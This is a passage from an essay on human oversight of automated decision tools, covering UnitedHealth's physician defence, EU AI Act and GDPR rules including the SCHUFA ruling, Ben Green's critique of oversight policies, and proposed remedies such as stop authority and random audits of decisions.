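The American case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better, though nobody has yet been blamed. UnitedHealth's defence is that only physicians deny coverage. If a court found particular denials indefensible, under that defence about 122 physicians would be responsible for them, however much the software, the review dates and the alleged targets had contributed. The clause that names the final decision-maker sets up this kind of crumple zone on paper before anything goes wrong.

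### What European law expects of the person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

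These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. So no one can yet say from experience whether Article 14 works.

The Act might have helped the Dutch reviewers by giving them a right to tools whose scores they could interpret. It would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as dividing by 26. On the hotline, Article 14 would let the worker reject the recommendation to close the call at 12 per cent. But this only helps if she can tell when the recommendation is wrong, and her two managers disagree about that.

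Data protection law instead restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for consent, contracts and specific laws. Having a person sign off each decision may not be enough to avoid the prohibition.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

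Under the ruling, the legal position depends partly on what people do with a score, which fits the evidence on joint decisions better than a rule about who signs. If Polish clerks still changed only one profile in 170, a court might well treat the profile as the decision. But the judges gave no threshold for "strongly", and a low override rate is an awkward test of dependence. A bank whose staff would have refused the same applicants anyway looks just as dependent as one whose staff never read the file. A bank could also appear less dependent, without helping anyone, by telling staff to reverse a few scores each month.

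### Green's objection

Ben Green, who co-wrote the experiments on how scores change people's priorities, examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty tools by giving a false sense of security. Officials and vendors can adopt a tool they couldn't otherwise defend by pointing to the human reviewer as the remedy for its flaws.

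His first claim is too strong as a general rule. Workers on the Allegheny County hotline were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong, and the Dane County judge did better than the assessment alone. But these people had useful information that the tools lacked, while the Dutch reviewers apparently didn't know why they had been given the claims to review.

The second claim seems stronger, and UnitedHealth's brief illustrates it. The company's main answer to the charge that software decided insurance claims is that physicians were involved. Their involvement also matters legally because the case depends on a promise that people would decide. This shows how valuable a human reviewer can be to an organisation even if she never changes a result, though it doesn't prove that the physicians' reviews are empty.

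Agencies should still keep their reviewers. Robodebt became worse when the department stopped checking averaged income with employers and left that work to the recipients. Green doesn't propose removing reviewers either, but he wants to move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before anyone used the tool.

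### Remedies, and the trouble with studying disasters

Because inquiries follow failures, they are a poor guide to which remedies work. Suppose 100 agencies install a tool, 60 of them ignore a lawyer's warning, and three of those 60 have scandals. Every inquiry would find an ignored warning and recommend listening to lawyers. But the other 57 agencies that ignored the warning had no scandal, and if ignoring it made no difference, all three scandals would still fall among the 60 about one time in five. Investigators never examine the 97 agencies without scandals, so they can't tell which arrangements prevent failure. They also know the outcome, which makes one memo among thousands look more obvious than it did at the time.

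An inquiry can still show that a proposed safeguard existed and failed. Robodebt had a form of review before adoption. The lawyers reached the right answer in 2014, but it changed nothing because officials could proceed without their consent. This suggests that a review without a veto is weak, though it doesn't refute Green's proposal, which adds public approval. No trial has compared agencies that need such approval with agencies that don't.

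Caputo proposes a version for US agencies with a stronger incentive, which is that courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools properly. Each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of every AI system it uses in an administrative action. It would also have to follow a formal process for any update that amounted to amending the rule the system applies. On the hotline, moving the threshold from 20 to 15 per cent would presumably count as such an update, so the agency could no longer do it quietly in a settings menu. The proposal is for courts to adopt and has no record of results, and an agency could meet the requirement to record a tool's purpose by writing only that it is to keep children safe.

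A simpler remedy is to name one person with the authority to stop the tool. The Dutch legal adviser and the Australian tribunal member saw the problem but lacked that authority. Australian ministers and department heads had it, but they also had savings to deliver. The person named should therefore be someone who loses nothing by stopping the tool, and perhaps someone who must sign a statement each year that it should continue. The experimental evidence on accountability is mixed, and the queueing model of supervisor approval shows that individual sign-off adds delay but not that it improves decisions. Authority to stop the whole system would avoid most of that delay because nobody would have to approve each case.

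Audits of overrides have the best evidence behind them, because records from bail courts and Allegheny County helped reveal when overrides are useful. But no study shows that decisions improve once an agency starts auditing. Records in Poland showed how rarely clerks intervened, but the system kept running until a court objected to its legal basis.

The American appeals suggest that auditors need a random sample of ordinary decisions that nobody challenged. An auditor who reads only appeals sees 18 per cent of the denials, and one who reads only overrides misses every case in which the person and the tool agreed on the wrong decision. The hotline agency could draw 50 closed calls a month at random and give the same files to both managers. Before seeing each other's answers, the managers would each mark the calls they would have investigated. If both object to a closure, the worker or the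 tool has probably made a mistake. If only one objects, the file should go to someone who can set the threshold and has to write it down as a number.
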